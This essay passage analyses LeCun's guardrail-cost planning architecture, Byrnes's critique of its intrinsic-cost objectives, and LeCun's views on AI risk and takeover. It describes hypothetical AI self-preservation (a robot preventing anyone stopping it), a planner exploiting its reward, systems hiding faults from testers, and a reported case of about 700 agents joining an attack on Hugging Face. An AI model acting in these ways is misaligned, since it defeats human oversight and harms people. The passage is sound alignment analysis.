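LeCun wants developers to build the goals in separately from the knowledge. In the design on LeCun's 2024 slides, the world model predicts the state after each action in a possible plan. A task objective measures how far the final state is from the goal. Guardrail objectives, which the system can't change, measure how dangerous each predicted state is. The system then searches for the plan with the lowest total cost:

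total cost = T(sₙ) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the predicted states, T is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. Suppose a robot has to carry a glass to the dishwasher. The short route has a task cost of 1, but it passes close to a crawling baby, so its guardrail cost is 10. The long route has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost, so the robot takes the long route.

LeCun contrasts this with language models, which he calls uncontrollable. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

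P = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate e of 0.1% per token, a 1,000-token answer has about a 37% chance of staying correct. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption", according to *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. It also doesn't account for a model noticing and correcting its mistakes, as coding agents do. His other objection is stronger. Developers can train a model to behave well on common requests, but people can always find unusual ones that the training didn't cover.

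In a post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely imitate people. He was disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, who wants to build a "Scientist AI" that makes truthful predictions and has no goals of its own. Bengio is concerned that systems trained to achieve outcomes can develop hidden objectives (Fortune, 2026). LeCun's description fits a model trained only to predict text. Current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for outcomes, so Bengio's concern applies to them too.

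LeCun wrote that his system "must" fulfil its goal and respect its guardrails. But if a guardrail is one term in a sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it. An absolute limit would solve that problem, but a guardrail can only respond to the states that the world model predicts. If the model doesn't predict that a glass will slip, or if the encoder has discarded a baby's presence as irrelevant detail, the planner won't detect the danger.

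### Byrnes's criticism

The hardest part is writing the objectives. LeCun's 2022 position paper puts them in an "Intrinsic Cost" module, which rates the system's "discomfort" in a given state of the world as a single number. Developers fix this module in advance, and a separate critic learns to estimate future discomfort. LeCun suggests the cost might include pain, hunger, curiosity, and social drives such as enjoying people's company and praise and disliking their pain.

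Byrnes (2023) argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some of these drives would work against human control. A robot that minimises hunger has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it recharging. A curious robot has a reason to escape from people who give it nothing new to explore. Alignment researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that staying in operation and gaining power help with almost any goal. LeCun told Fridman that AI won't want to dominate people unless someone hardwires that desire. He said evolution did this in chimpanzees but not in orangutans. This doesn't answer Byrnes, because a planner can seek power as a means to another goal without wanting it for its own sake.

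The social drives are supposed to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases. Byrnes therefore tries to work out how someone might build them:

1. People watch videos from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 for things such as whether people nearby are happy, praising the robot or in pain.
2. Developers combine the ratings into one score and train a network to predict it.
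3. They freeze this network and put it in the Intrinsic Cost module.

A robot could then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them endless heroin, as long as they kept thanking it. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect otherwise, though he doesn't claim that the robot would do exactly this. The frozen network may be wrong about situations unlike those in its training videos, and the critic about plans unlike any the robot has tried.

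Planning makes both problems worse, because the system searches for whatever plan scores best on its objective. If the frozen network misclassifies a strange texture in a film as human joy, a good planner may find that texture and play the film on a loop. A better world model gives the planner more ways to exploit such errors, so the ability LeCun most wants to add would also make a badly written objective more dangerous. Byrnes thinks penalizing unusual plans is promising, but the obvious versions would also stop the system from learning or inventing anything new.

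In the discussion below the essay, a reader pointed out that the cost module would receive the world model's learned features, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make one of the problems less severe but would create another, because those features keep changing as the system learns, while the module stays fixed. A guardrail that depends on a particular feature for "person" could stop working if the feature's meaning changed. Natural abstractions would help most here, because the guardrail could rely on a stable concept that humans would recognise. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) answers Byrnes by proposing changes to LeCun's architecture.

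LeCun generally responds to such worries by saying that engineers will improve the guardrails step by step. He told Fridman that designing them is "not a simple problem" and that no mathematical proof will show a system to be safe. He expects some systems to do unexpected things and developers to correct them, much as engineers spent decades making jet engines reliable. If one system goes rogue, he argues, people can use well-behaved systems against it.

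This is a reasonable way to deal with failures that developers can see and survive. But a system that has learned to look safe might hide its faults from the people testing it, which a faulty engine can't do. Byrnes also notes that well-behaved systems can't police the others if nobody knows how to build well-behaved ones, and thinks researchers should stop work on the rest of the design until they solve this problem. LeCun's design has a separate part for the objectives, so researchers know where to work, but it doesn't specify what the objectives should be.

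### Which dangers depend on physical knowledge

LeCun has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction, saying current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). Part of his reasoning is that language models won't reach human-level intelligence without a physical world model. According to *Highlights*, his other views on risk make more sense if language models won't lead to superintelligence.

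But an AI system doesn't need every human ability to do serious harm.

| Possible harm | Physical knowledge needed | LeCun's main reason not to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into computer systems | Little | Better security engineering will prevent it |
| Manipulating people | Little | People's own AI assistants will filter it out |
| Helping someone make a biological weapon | A lot, though the person may have some of it | Written instructions can't replace practical experience |
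| Taking control from humanity | A lot, unless people cooperate | Progress will be gradual, and good systems will restrain bad ones |

Only the answer about weapons depends directly on the limits of text. LeCun told Fridman that even 50 experienced engineers with precise instructions for building a rocket engine would blow up a dozen engines before one worked. Text does seem to be a poor source of such practical knowledge, but a language model could still help someone who already has it by suggesting why an experiment failed.

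Recent evidence suggests, however, that AI agents can do damage through computer attacks without knowing how physical objects behave. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) reports that LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain agents during tests. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said in Seoul that better system design and safety engineering can control such risks. He may be right about the sandboxes, but his argument concerns containment rather than what agents must understand to do damage.

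Manipulation also depends mainly on knowledge of people, and text contains a lot of it. LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages the way spam filters block unwanted email. These assistants would need to be about as capable as the attacker's system and reliably loyal to their users, so this defense depends on solving the alignment problem.

LeCun's statements about controlling language models are also hard to reconcile. In February 2026 he called them intrinsically unsafe, and in October he said that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous answers. If the earlier statement is right, people are safe from language models mainly because the models aren't capable enough to harm them. That protection weakens as the models improve, and he already accepts that they are good at software and mathematics.

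A complete takeover would require much more physical competence, because somebody or something has to keep power stations and chip factories running. A system without robots would need people to do that work, though it might be able to pay or deceive them. Any protection from language models' lack of physical skill may also be temporary. If the models speed up AI research, they could help build the planning systems LeCun has in mind. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he said in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive within five to ten years, probably through designs other than language models.

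Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models are a dead end, but he puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within 50 years at more than 10%. Byrnes thinks he and LeCun disagree most about whether a human-level system built to LeCun's own design would do what people tell it.
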